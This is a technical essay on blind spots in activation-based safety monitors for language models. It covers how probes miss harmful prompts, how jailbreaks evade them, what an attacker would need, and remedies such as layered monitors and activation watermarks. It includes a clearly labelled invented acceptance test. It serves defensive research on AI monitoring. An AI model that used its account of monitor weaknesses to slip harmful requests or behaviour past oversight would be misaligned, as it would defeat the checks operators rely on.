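A monitor can miss a harmful prompt that produces the same reading as a harmless one. But if the two prompts also share everything that the model uses, the model cannot respond to them differently. Blind spots are therefore most dangerous when the model uses information that the monitor does not read.

### Equal full states fix the next token

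Let $L_i$ be the part of the network after layer $i$, which turns the full state $F_i(x)$ into next-token probabilities. For two prompts $x$ and $x'$,

$$F_i(x) = F_i(x') \;\Rightarrow\; L_i(F_i(x)) = L_i(F_i(x')).$$

When two inputs merge into the same full state, the model's later layers can't distinguish them, for the same reason that no probe can. If a request for a weapons recipe had the same full state as a request for a bread recipe, the model would be equally likely to begin either reply with "Preheat". Random sampling might still pick different words, but no more often than if a user sent the same prompt twice.

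The argument is complete for a network that gives its whole answer in one pass, such as an image classifier. A chatbot needs a new pass for every token of its reply, and matching states in the pass over the prompt don't guarantee matching states in later passes. Suppose two prompts have the same full state at layer 20 but different states at layers 1 to 19. The first token of the reply has the same probabilities for both prompts. To produce the second token, the model runs the first through all its layers, and at each layer attention draws on the prompt's states from the layer below. The first token's states can pick up the differences between the prompts before layer 20, so the probabilities for the second token may differ.

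Attention uses keys, which help determine how much weight a position gets, and values, which are the content it passes on. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) prove that if the positions where two prompts differ had the same keys and values at every layer, the network would compute exactly the same states at all the other positions. A match at a single layer does not meet this condition. The proof goes layer by layer and holds for any transformer, trained or not.

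The guarantee covers a whole reply if the full states still match after each new token. The probabilities for the next token can differ only at a step where the full states already differ, so a monitor that rereads the whole layer after every token always receives some sign of the difference. A monitor that reads only the prompt might not. For text, this gap is theoretical so far, because the collision tests found no two prompts that shared even their last-token state.

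The reading must also include everything that passes through the layer. Most modern networks have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Suppose a block outputs $f(x)$, the next layer receives $x + f(x)$, and $f(3) = f(5) = 0$. A monitor that reads only $f(x)$ receives 0 for both inputs, while the next layer receives 3 and 5. For this reason, Feather and colleagues matched activations only at stages where all the branches of a network rejoin.

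### Equal last-token states leave the answer open

Some monitors read only the last token's state at a middle layer. Two prompts that produce the same state there can lead to different next tokens, because later layers bring in information from other positions. Suppose the last token's state is 1 for both prompts and the next layer adds the average of the earlier positions' states. If those states are all 0 for one prompt and all 4 for the other, the last token's state becomes 1 for the first prompt and 5 for the second.

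Researchers can locate a model's answer by copying an internal state from one run into another. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave Llama-3-8B pairs of addition problems and copied the last token's state from the first problem into the run on the second. From layer 17 of 32 onwards, the model always gave the first problem's sum. At earlier layers it never did, so two problems could share a last-token state there and still have different answers.

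The information can also arrive in pieces. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traced how a Llama model counts forward from a given weekday. The number of days reached the last position at layer 15, but the result appeared there only around layer 18, after the starting day had arrived. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found that, in a model that answers questions about pictures, the last token holds a pointer to the answer before it holds the answer itself. Copying the token's state at layer 24 transferred the pointer in 79% of cases, but copying transferred the answer, a letter, only from layer 30.

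Gao and Gao's experiments show how much information late layers can still take from earlier tokens. They gave Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a list of sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" and asked it to label another. Swapping the two labels throughout the list reversed the answer. Transferring only the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect. A monitor that reads only the last token at layer 20 would miss most of what decides the answer.

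How late the other positions still matter varies across models and tasks. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked models for the capital of Italy and replaced the states for "Italy" with those for "France". Replacing them in early layers changed the answer to "Paris", but replacing them in the top third of the layers left it as "Rome". They also replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors. For capitals, this did no harm in roughly the last 30% of the layers. For simple sums in a different model, it was harmless only in the last 10%, and on a reading comprehension test two of three models never fully recovered their accuracy.

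An assessor can use the same technique on a monitored model by copying the last token's state from a harmless prompt into the run on a harmful one, at the layer the monitor reads. If the model still gives the harmful answer, the information behind it comes from positions the monitor ignores. If the answer becomes harmless, the last position already holds the decisive information, according to the interpretation of such tests in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). But that result applies only to the next token, even at the final layer, because later tokens can attend to the whole prompt again.

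These experiments create combinations of states that real prompts might never produce. They show that two prompts with the same last-token state could still lead to different behaviour, but they do not show that such prompts exist. However, a monitor can fail without an exact match, as the misses on long prompts and jailbreak templates showed. If a probe reduces the state to one score, that score determines even less of the model's behaviour than the full state does.

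### When the harm is in the input

Some monitors must tell two inputs apart even if the network behaves the same way on both. An upload filter, for instance, has to flag a forbidden picture whatever the network does next. If a forbidden and a permitted picture produce the same internal state, the filter gives both the same verdict, and one of the verdicts is wrong. The altered digits are an example, since the network had to put the 3 and the 6 in the same class.

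The same reply can also be safe for one input and dangerous for another. For example, two users might send a model photographs of mushrooms, one edible and one poisonous. If the model cannot distinguish the photographs and tells both users that their mushroom is safe to eat, one of them may be poisoned. An assessor therefore has to judge each reply together with the input it answers.

The argument about equal states is more reassuring for a monitor that looks for harmful requests, because a request for a weapons recipe does little damage if the model treats it throughout as a request for a bread recipe. But the monitor would miss the request, and the operator may still want to know about it, for instance to close the account.

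### Small differences that later layers amplify

States that are merely close give almost the same probe score, but the model can still choose different tokens. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition. Let $z_1$ be the logit of the leading token and $z_v$ that of a competitor, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_v$ be the changes in these logits. The competitor overtakes the leader if

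$$\Delta_v - \Delta_1 \;>\; z_1 - z_v.$$

For example, suppose the logits are 10.00 for "Sorry" and 9.98 for "Sure". If the first falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.02, the model begins with "Sure" instead of a refusal. If the gap had been 2, the same changes would not have affected the choice. An assessor who finds two close states should therefore check the gap between the leading tokens as well as the distance between the states.

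Du and colleagues ran the same prompts through the same models in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats that round differently. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling could not cause differences. Across six models, between 49% and 100% of the replies differed. TinyLlama's replies differed on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. At the point where the replies diverged, the top two tokens had equal logits in BF16 in 30 of these cases. In the other 29, the gap was at least 0.001, and the researchers attribute the switch to rounding errors that had built up earlier. The size of the error in the hidden states did not predict which replies would differ.

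In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered the embeddings of a prompt in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting difference in the model's internal states grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. This pattern favours monitors that read a middle layer, where the difference is near its largest. The original and altered runs then typically produced the same tokens for a while, and their states sometimes moved closer together. Once a single token differed, the runs diverged quickly. A monitor that keeps reading during the reply therefore has another chance to tell them apart.

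Most tiny differences have no effect. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved prompt embeddings for Llama-3.1-8B in microscopic steps. More than half of the steps left the final state unchanged, while a few caused sudden jumps. Where two tokens were nearly tied, the higher-ranked token changed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time. These steps are far smaller than the difference between ordinary tokens, so users cannot produce them by rewording a prompt.

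Larger changes can also cross a sharp boundary. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) blended the last-token states of two prompts after the first layer. When the prompts had different continuations, the output barely changed at first as the blend shifted from one prompt to the other, then jumped, then barely changed again. The jump was sharper in larger models. Two nearby states on opposite sides of such a boundary could therefore lead to different outputs, although a blended state need not correspond to any prompt.

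None of these experiments measured whether replies became more or less harmful. Changes in wording often have little practical effect. In one of Du and colleagues' programming tests, only 26% of the replies were identical in both formats, but 98% had the same outcome when the researchers ran the code. On mathematics, however, 19 of 100 answers from the same model switched between right and wrong.

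Whether a blind spot could hide harmful behaviour also depends on what the monitor is supposed to detect. If a model refuses only one of two nearly identical dangerous requests, a monitor for dangerous requests should still flag both. Only a monitor that has to predict the model's reply would need to tell them apart.

### When tools or earlier turns differ

The same model output can have different consequences in different settings. Suppose an AI agent receives the same text in two settings and issues the same command to delete a folder. The folder is a disposable copy in one and holds a hospital's records in the other. If the text doesn't show which, the model's internal states are the same and no activation monitor can tell the cases apart. The operator has to check the agent's permissions and the command's target.

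Earlier turns of a conversation affect the model's full internal state if they are part of the prompt, and a monitor can then miss them only by reading too few positions. If the software has removed them to save space, or if they took place in a separate conversation, neither the monitor nor the model has access to them. A user could then spread a harmful project over several requests that each look harmless on their own, so the comparison should be between whole sequences of requests rather than single prompts.

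The monitored run may also differ from the one that produced the reply. Du and colleagues point out that an operator may serve one model in BF16 on some machines and in FP16 on others. If an auditor replays a logged prompt in the wrong format, the internal states will differ slightly, and the auditor may end up judging a reply the user never received.

The table lists what each kind of match implies, assuming the model's weights and number format stay the same except where noted.

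| What coincides | Can behaviour differ? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full state after every token so far | No, apart from chance in sampling | Follows from the definition |
| Full state for the prompt only | First token: no. Later tokens: possibly | Follows from how attention works; no known example in text |
| Last-token state at a middle layer | Yes, from the first token | Copied states in Yan's addition problems |
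| Last-token state at the final layer | First token: no. Later tokens: yes | Follows from how attention works |
| Probe score | Yes | Harmful requests missed in long prompts and templates |
| Full state, but the inputs have different true labels | Output: no. Harm: yes | A 3 and a 6 with identical states |
| Full state, approximately | Yes, especially near a tie | Replies in two number formats, from Du and colleagues |
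| Full state, but tools or surroundings differ | Output: no. Consequences: yes | Follows from the definition |

### What an attacker would need

To exploit a blind spot, an attacker needs an input that can reach the model. The altered digits qualify if the attacker can upload image files. For text, the counting argument proves that some long prompts share a last-token state, but it does not give an example of such a pair, let alone a pair with one harmful and one harmless request.

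A researcher who fools a monitor by editing a model's internal states has not shown that a user could do so with a prompt. One way to edit these states is steering, which adds a vector to them to change the model's behaviour. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under their assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the steered states, because prompts reach only isolated points in the space of states. Even if a researcher chooses the vector so that the state at one position matches another prompt's, the states at the next position almost surely differ. They also searched for matching prompts in three language models and found none. The proof covers only exact matches, so a prompt might still produce states close enough to get the same verdict from a monitor.

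The input must also remain harmful. For a filter that judges pictures, this only requires that a person can still see the forbidden content, so unrecognisable metamers would fail. The digits show that an input can change its class while the hidden state stays the same. For a chatbot, the input must still produce the harmful answer. If the full state exactly matches that of a harmless prompt, the model starts its reply as it would for the harmless prompt, which works against the attacker. A text attack therefore has to preserve the differences from the harmless prompt that the model uses, while hiding them from the monitor.

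An attacker needs to know something about the monitor to find such an input deliberately. In the image experiments, the researchers had full access to the network they tested and chose the layer themselves. Anyone can obtain the hidden states of an open-weight model, but not necessarily the operator's probe and threshold. With a closed model, an outsider may learn only whether the service blocked a request. An attacker without this knowledge can still succeed by luck or by trying many prompts, so secrecy alone does not make a monitor safe.

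Finally, a blind spot can hide harmful behaviour only if no other check catches the input. The image experiments do not meet this requirement because they did not include a complete safety system. However, they suggest that a second check would often help, because a different network usually responds differently to a metamer than to the original. Feather and colleagues also found that a metamer's activations generally still differed from the original's at stages before the matched one. For text, a separate classifier can read the words themselves, which are never the same for two different prompts.

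If a probe decides which exchanges go on to a stronger classifier, the classifier cannot catch the requests that the probe misses, because it never receives them. An independent check on the reply, or on a random sample of the traffic that the probe has cleared, would not have this weakness.

### Why successful attacks do not demonstrate collisions

Published attacks have sharply lowered the detection rates of some activation monitors. They were less effective against some monitor designs, and they reduced performance on a complex task.

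Such results concern information that a monitor does not use, rather than harmful and harmless prompts that produce identical internal states. An attack on a chatbot succeeds only if the model does what the attacker wants. If the model's full state matched that of a harmless prompt after every token, the model would reply as it does to the harmless prompt. A successful attack must therefore produce states that differ from harmless ones in some direction, or at some token position, that affects the model's behaviour but not the monitor's verdict.

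If a monitor misses a difference between two prompts' hidden states, a monitor with different weights, or one that reads more positions, may detect it. No change to the probe would help if the hidden states were identical. An attack's success rate therefore measures how well one monitor holds up against one attack method, and does not estimate how many prompts share a hidden state.

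## Reducing a blind spot and checking that it shrank

The easiest way to shrink a blind spot is to have the monitor read more of the network's state. Running a second monitor takes more compute. Retraining the guarded model usually takes the most work, and retraining it for robustness can enlarge the blind spot.

### Reading more layers and positions

Suppose a monitor that receives the reading $R_1(x)$ gains a second reading, $R_2(x)$. It now fails to distinguish $x'$ from $x$ only if the two match on both readings, so the set of indistinguishable inputs is

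$$\{x' : R_1(x') = R_1(x)\} \;\cap\; \{x' : R_2(x') = R_2(x)\}.$$

This set is never larger than the old one, but it stays the same if $R_1$ already determines $R_2$. For example, the full state of layer 12 determines that of layer 20, so a monitor that reads all of layer 12 can't distinguish any more inputs by also reading layer 20. Adding an earlier layer can restore distinctions that the network has since lost. If the monitor reads only the last token, adding a later layer can also help, because attention has brought information from more of the prompt into that token's state.

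Adding linear probes to the same reading addresses a different problem, which is that the existing probe discards information in that reading. Even ten probes leave nearly all directions unmeasured, so the extra ones help only if they learn distinctions that matter, for instance by training on prompts the old probe missed. They also add false alarms. If each of ten probes independently flags 1% of harmless prompts and any one can raise the alarm, the monitor flags 9.6% of harmless prompts.

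Changing how the probe combines tokens can help more than retraining the same design. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs 100 times from different random starting points and measured test error, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Choosing the best run on validation data instead of a typical one usually lowered this error by about 0.003. Replacing the mean-based linear probe with the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

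A monitor can also read too little of the conversation, since a reply such as "Yes, both at once" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced two text classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's reply, with a single classifier that reads them together. Testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a strategy as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the questions. The testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. The rate roughly halved, but at the old rate they would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts, so part of the difference may be luck.

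Reading more positions takes more memory. At 16 bits per coordinate, one layer's states for a prompt of a million tokens take up about 8 gigabytes. A deployed monitor can discard most of them as it goes, because a ten-token average needs only the last ten scores. Discarding them is harder during training, which uses the same states many times. Kramár and colleagues could not fit all their long-prompt states into their processors' memory.

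### Adding a second monitor

Adding a monitor that reads the text can reduce the blind spot, because this monitor does not depend on which inputs the guarded network has merged. If the text monitor is itself a neural network, it has its own blind spot, but a harmful prompt must fall in both blind spots to go undetected. The experiments with metamers support this remedy, because most of the merged inputs were specific to one network.

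That evidence comes from images and sound, and it may apply less well to text if the monitors share training. Two language models trained on similar web pages may miss the same things, and two monitors trained on the same labels can learn the same labelling mistakes. Suppose a probe and a text classifier each miss 10% of harmful prompts. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss the same prompts. An assessor should therefore measure how often both fail on the same prompt instead of multiplying their miss rates.

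In tests on a fixed collection of jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers picked up partly different signals and that combining them worked better than using either alone. The table compares four systems they built, with computation shown relative to the single classifier that reads the whole exchange.

| System | Computation | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
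| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 0.67 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 1 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.19 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a probe combined with a classifier | under 0.025 | lowest rate of the four |

In the third system, the small classifier uses a third as much computation per exchange as the large one. It reads every exchange and passes about 10% to the large one, so it accounts for roughly 77% of the computation. Replacing it with a probe removes most of that. The system with probes flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for a system that Anthropic had described earlier.

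The comparison is not controlled, because the guarded model, the test questions and the testers' rewards changed along the way. In over 1,700 hours, testers found no single strategy that got the system with probes to answer all eight questions in detail. Paid testers had found none for the third system either, but experts outside the reward programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

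Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash by giving the probe two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to Flash. When it sent 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty was large. They estimate that a combination can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error rose again when the probe sent Flash more prompts than in the best setting. Replacing Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs more, gave worse results at every level of spending.

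### When the first monitor is confidently wrong

This arrangement works only if the probe gives doubtful prompts a middling score, because the second monitor never receives a harmful prompt that the probe confidently clears. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) measured this failure in a system with three stages: a filter that looks for fixed text patterns, a lightweight classifier that judges prompts by their vocabulary, and a neural network. It used F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best lightweight classifier scored 0.968 on familiar kinds of attack. On unfamiliar ones, the system scored 0.435 without the neural network. The lightweight classifier was confident about 80% of those prompts, and sending the other 20% to the neural network raised the score to only 0.573. A probe can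 fail in the same way when a harmful prompt produces a state that resembles the harmless training examples.

The operator can reduce this risk by sending the second monitor a random sample of the prompts that the probe has cleared. Suppose the probe clears 10 million prompts a week and 1 in 10,000 of them is harmful. A 1% sample would contain about 10 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. That is enough to reveal that the probe is missing some, but the other 990 or so would still get through.

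### Penalising label information that the classifier ignores

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute excessive merging partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Once a network classifies its training images correctly from a few clues, using the others does little to reduce this loss. In their invertible network, the label could be predicted about as well from the variables $z_n$, which the classifier ignored, as from the logits $z_s$.

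Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from $z_n$. For an image with the correct label $y$, the loss is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\Big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) \;+\; \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. For the second term, training adjusts the second classifier's weights $\phi$ to improve its predictions and the network's weights $\theta$ to make them worse. The network can reduce the loss by moving information about the label out of $z_n$. Because the network is invertible, that information has to go into $z_s$.

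The researchers also proved a theorem about what happens when the images change, for example when a misleading clue disappears. It presupposes that training has succeeded, so that $z_n$ contains no information about the label, and it makes two assumptions about the change:

- $z_n$ does not become more informative about the label.
- Knowing $z_n$ does not make $z_s$ more informative about the label than $z_s$ is alone.

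The second assumption rules out labels that depend on a combination of $z_s$ and $z_n$. Suppose $z_s$ and $z_n$ each contain one random bit, and the label indicates whether the two bits are equal. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it.

Under these assumptions, the mutual information $I$ between the label and a changed image $x$ satisfies

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n) \;\le\; 0 + I(y;z_s).$$

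The logits cannot contain more information about the label than the changed image they come from, so the two sides are equal and the logits keep all of that image's information about its label. The published theorem equates the information in the logits with that in the original images, but the proof establishes equality only with the changed ones.

On MNIST, the new loss barely changed the test error, which was 0.38% compared with 0.39%. A classifier trained on $z_n$ alone misclassified 27.7% of test digits, up from 0.34%. When the researchers varied $z_n$ with the logits fixed, the style of a digit changed but not which digit it was. However, the classifier could still identify about 72% of the digits from $z_n$, where guessing would get about 10%, so the theorem's premise did not hold exactly.

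The loss also helped when a misleading clue disappeared. When one extra pixel had revealed the digit during training, the invertible network's error rate fell from 57% to 35%. When background textures had revealed it, the error rate fell from 74% to 60%. Both are large improvements, but the remaining error rates would still be far too high for a safety monitor.

The proof requires an invertible network, and ordinary language models are not designed to be invertible. The diagnostic part of the method is easier to apply to them. An assessor can train a second probe on the layers or positions that a monitor ignores and test whether the probe detects harmful prompts that the monitor misses. If it does, the assessor learns where else the monitor should read, without retraining the model.

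### Training harmful replies to leave a mark

Another approach trains the model to put the relevant difference in the part of its internal states that the monitor reads. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key to generate a random direction $w$ in the space of hidden states, then fine-tunes the model so that its states point towards $w$ when it writes a harmful reply and away from $w$ when it writes a harmless one. A further term in the loss penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities, so that its answers stay much the same.

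The monitor measures how closely the state $h_t$ at each token of the reply lines up with the secret direction:

$$c_t = \frac{h_t \cdot w}{\lVert h_t \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The monitor averages these values over the reply, giving more weight to later tokens, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/64$, so a state is unlikely to line up with $w$ by accident. An attacker who knows the method but not the key cannot reproduce the monitor exactly.

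Aremu and colleagues compared the watermark with an ordinary probe and two text classifiers, setting every monitor to flag 1% of harmless replies. Against attackers who knew how the monitors worked but didn't have the key, the watermark's miss rate on harmful replies was less than half that of the next-best monitor. It also missed the fewest in three of four tests with attacks not designed to evade the monitor, though it still missed a substantial share in most of these tests. The fine-tuning lowered scores on most of seven standard benchmarks, by up to about two percentage points.

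The watermark mainly addresses information that an ordinary probe does not read. It has three weaknesses as a remedy for blind spots. First, other AI models labelled the examples as harmful or harmless, so the watermark can inherit their mistakes. Second, the model can learn to leave the mark only on behaviour that resembles its training examples. Third, two inputs that produce the same state at the monitored layer produce the same mark. The tests also excluded attackers who can query the monitor.

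### How robust training can backfire

Developers often train a classifier to keep its decision when an input changes slightly. This helps if the change does not affect the true label. However, a monitor that never raises an alarm is perfectly robust, because no change to a prompt can alter its decision, but it misses everything it should detect.

A less extreme monitor can have the same problem. Suppose a monitor receives only the drug dose mentioned in a question and should flag doses above 5 grams. Its training data contain a harmless question about 4 grams and a dangerous one about 9 grams. The developer requires it to give every dose within 2 grams of a training example the same verdict as that example. The monitor must then clear everything from 2 to 6 grams and flag everything from 7 to 11. It gets both training examples right, but it clears doses between 5 and 6 grams, which it should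 flag.

A radius of 0.5 would avoid this error, but the monitor could still flag a harmless question about 3 grams. No single radius suits every example, because some are much closer to the boundary than others. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that finding a distance measure that avoids this problem is as hard as solving the original classification task. Under such a measure, every input would be closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another label, so a classifier could copy the label of the nearest known example.

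### Certified robustness on altered digits

The first evidence for this effect in trained classifiers was mixed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, altered 100 MNIST digits in two ways and asked 40 people what they saw. The first method changed a few pixels a lot. People gave about half of those images a new label, and on the relabelled images an ordinary classifier agreed with them 54% of the time, while robust classifiers ranged from 27% to 58%. The second method changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. People relabelled 21% of those images, but the ordinary classifier and nearly all the robust ones agreed with none of the new labels, so this test could not show whether robust training had done any harm.

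The 2020 experiments used a different ordinary network and found a clearer gap. This network agreed with people on 80% of the relabelled images with few changed pixels, compared with 27% to 58% for the robust classifiers. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, it agreed on 33%, compared with 0% to 19%, though people had relabelled only about 21 images of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with a range of protected radii and found that the larger the radius, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered images. Even networks trained with radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary one did. The effect extended beyond the protected radius, as it did in the robust photograph classifiers that Balasubramanian and colleagues tested.

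One of the defences came with a proof that, for 87% of MNIST test images, the classifier would keep the correct label if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 images within this limit. The classifier gave 96% of them their original label, but it agreed with people on only about 60%, because people now saw a different digit in many of them. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

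The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's decision stays the same, not that the decision is still right. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are clean and centred, and images like the altered ones may never appear in the data. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, but the networks trained with large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

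### When the trade-off applies to a monitor

The trade-off applies when a developer trains a monitor to ignore all changes up to a certain size and some of those changes make a harmless request harmful. The number of changed words is a poor measure of size, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Distance between hidden states can also be misleading, because two drug names may have almost the same state in a middle layer. A probe trained to ignore small changes there could learn to ignore which drug the user means.

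The developer can check for this before training by measuring the distance between the states of harmful and harmless prompts that are otherwise alike. If the closest such pair is 1.5 apart, a protected radius below 0.75 keeps the regions around the two states from overlapping. A radius of 2 would require the monitor to give the two prompts both the same verdict and different verdicts. If the pair is missing from the training data, the monitor may learn the wrong verdict for one of them, as it did for the doses between 5 and 6 grams.

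Training can avoid this problem by using changes that people have checked, such as paraphrases that keep a harmful request harmful. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that the result concerns a classifier's final decisions and implies nothing about the network's internal layers. They cite work in which robust networks were less likely to give similar logits to images with different labels. Metamers from robust networks were also easier for people to recognise. An operator who switches to a more robust language model therefore cannot predict from these results whether more or fewer different prompts will get the same reading from the monitor.

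A test should start from both harmful and harmless inputs. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues revisited the two-spheres problem with a classifier that ignored 10 of 500 coordinates. It could underestimate a point's distance from the centre but never overestimate it, so moving points around on the outer sphere caused errors that never appeared on the inner sphere. An assessor who altered only inner-sphere inputs would have seen no change in the decision and concluded that the classifier was sound.

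### An acceptance check, worked through

The following monitor and all its figures are invented. It should flag requests for help getting into someone else's computer or account without permission. The old version reads the last token's 4,096-coordinate state at layer 20. The new version also reads that token's state at layer 12. Both store the states at 8 bits per coordinate, and both use a threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic. If the new version flagged a larger share, it could seem better just by raising more alarms.

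The assessor writes 1,000 matched pairs of prompts that neither version has trained on. The two prompts in a pair share a topic and format and have nearly the same wording, but the owner has agreed in only one of them. Several people check the labels. The operator decides in advance to accept the new version if the 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful prompts that both the probe and a second monitor miss lies entirely below 5%. The second monitor is a text classifier that another team trained on different labels.

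| Invented results | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the reading | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Smallest distance within a pair | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| The same, relative to the average length of a reading | 3.75% | 5% |
| Rounding step below which no pair can collide | 0.0141 | 0.0166 |
| Rounding step in use | 0.0157 | 0.0157 |
| Harmful prompts missed, out of 1,000 | 250 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, out of 1,000 | 140 | 65 |
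| Harmful prompts missed by both monitors | 55 | 27 |

The smallest distance is the separation margin. Von Strauss reports the distance at the lowest 1% instead, because the minimum is sensitive to outliers and numerical noise. A safety check should also report the minimum, since an attacker may be looking for such an outlier. The relative figure accounts for scale, because multiplying every state by ten would multiply the margin by ten without making the prompts any easier to tell apart.

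The largest coordinate in either layer is 2, so 8 bits give a rounding step of $4/255$, or about 0.0157. The safe limit for this step is the margin divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. For the old version the limit is $0.9/64$, or 0.0141, so rounding might have made some pairs collide, and the assessor would have to compare the rounded states directly. The new version's limit is 0.0166, which is above the rounding step, so every tested pair must still have two different readings after rounding. Its 90 misses therefore come from the probe or the threshold, and another probe on the same reading might catch some of them.

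The text classifier misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. If its errors were independent of the probe's, it would miss about 9 of the 90 prompts that the probe misses, but it misses 27. Their errors are correlated, and someone should read those 27 prompts to find out why. Together, the two monitors miss 2.7% of the harmful prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9% to 3.9%, so the new version passes.

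The pass holds only if the text classifier reads all the traffic. If the operator sends it only prompts with doubtful probe scores, it may never receive many of the 63 prompts it would have caught, and the combined miss rate could rise to as much as 9%.

A monitor that passes may still have a blind spot. The margin of 1.5 is the smallest distance among 1,000 pairs, and an untested pair may be closer. The confidence interval applies to prompts like those in the test, but an attacker can choose other kinds. The pairs differ only in whether the owner agreed, so they provide no evidence about requests in another language or harm that builds up over a long conversation. If the developer uses the 90 misses to improve the probe, the assessor needs new pairs for the next test. A new version of the model or a different number format changes the hidden states, so the operator has to repeat the whole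 check after either change.
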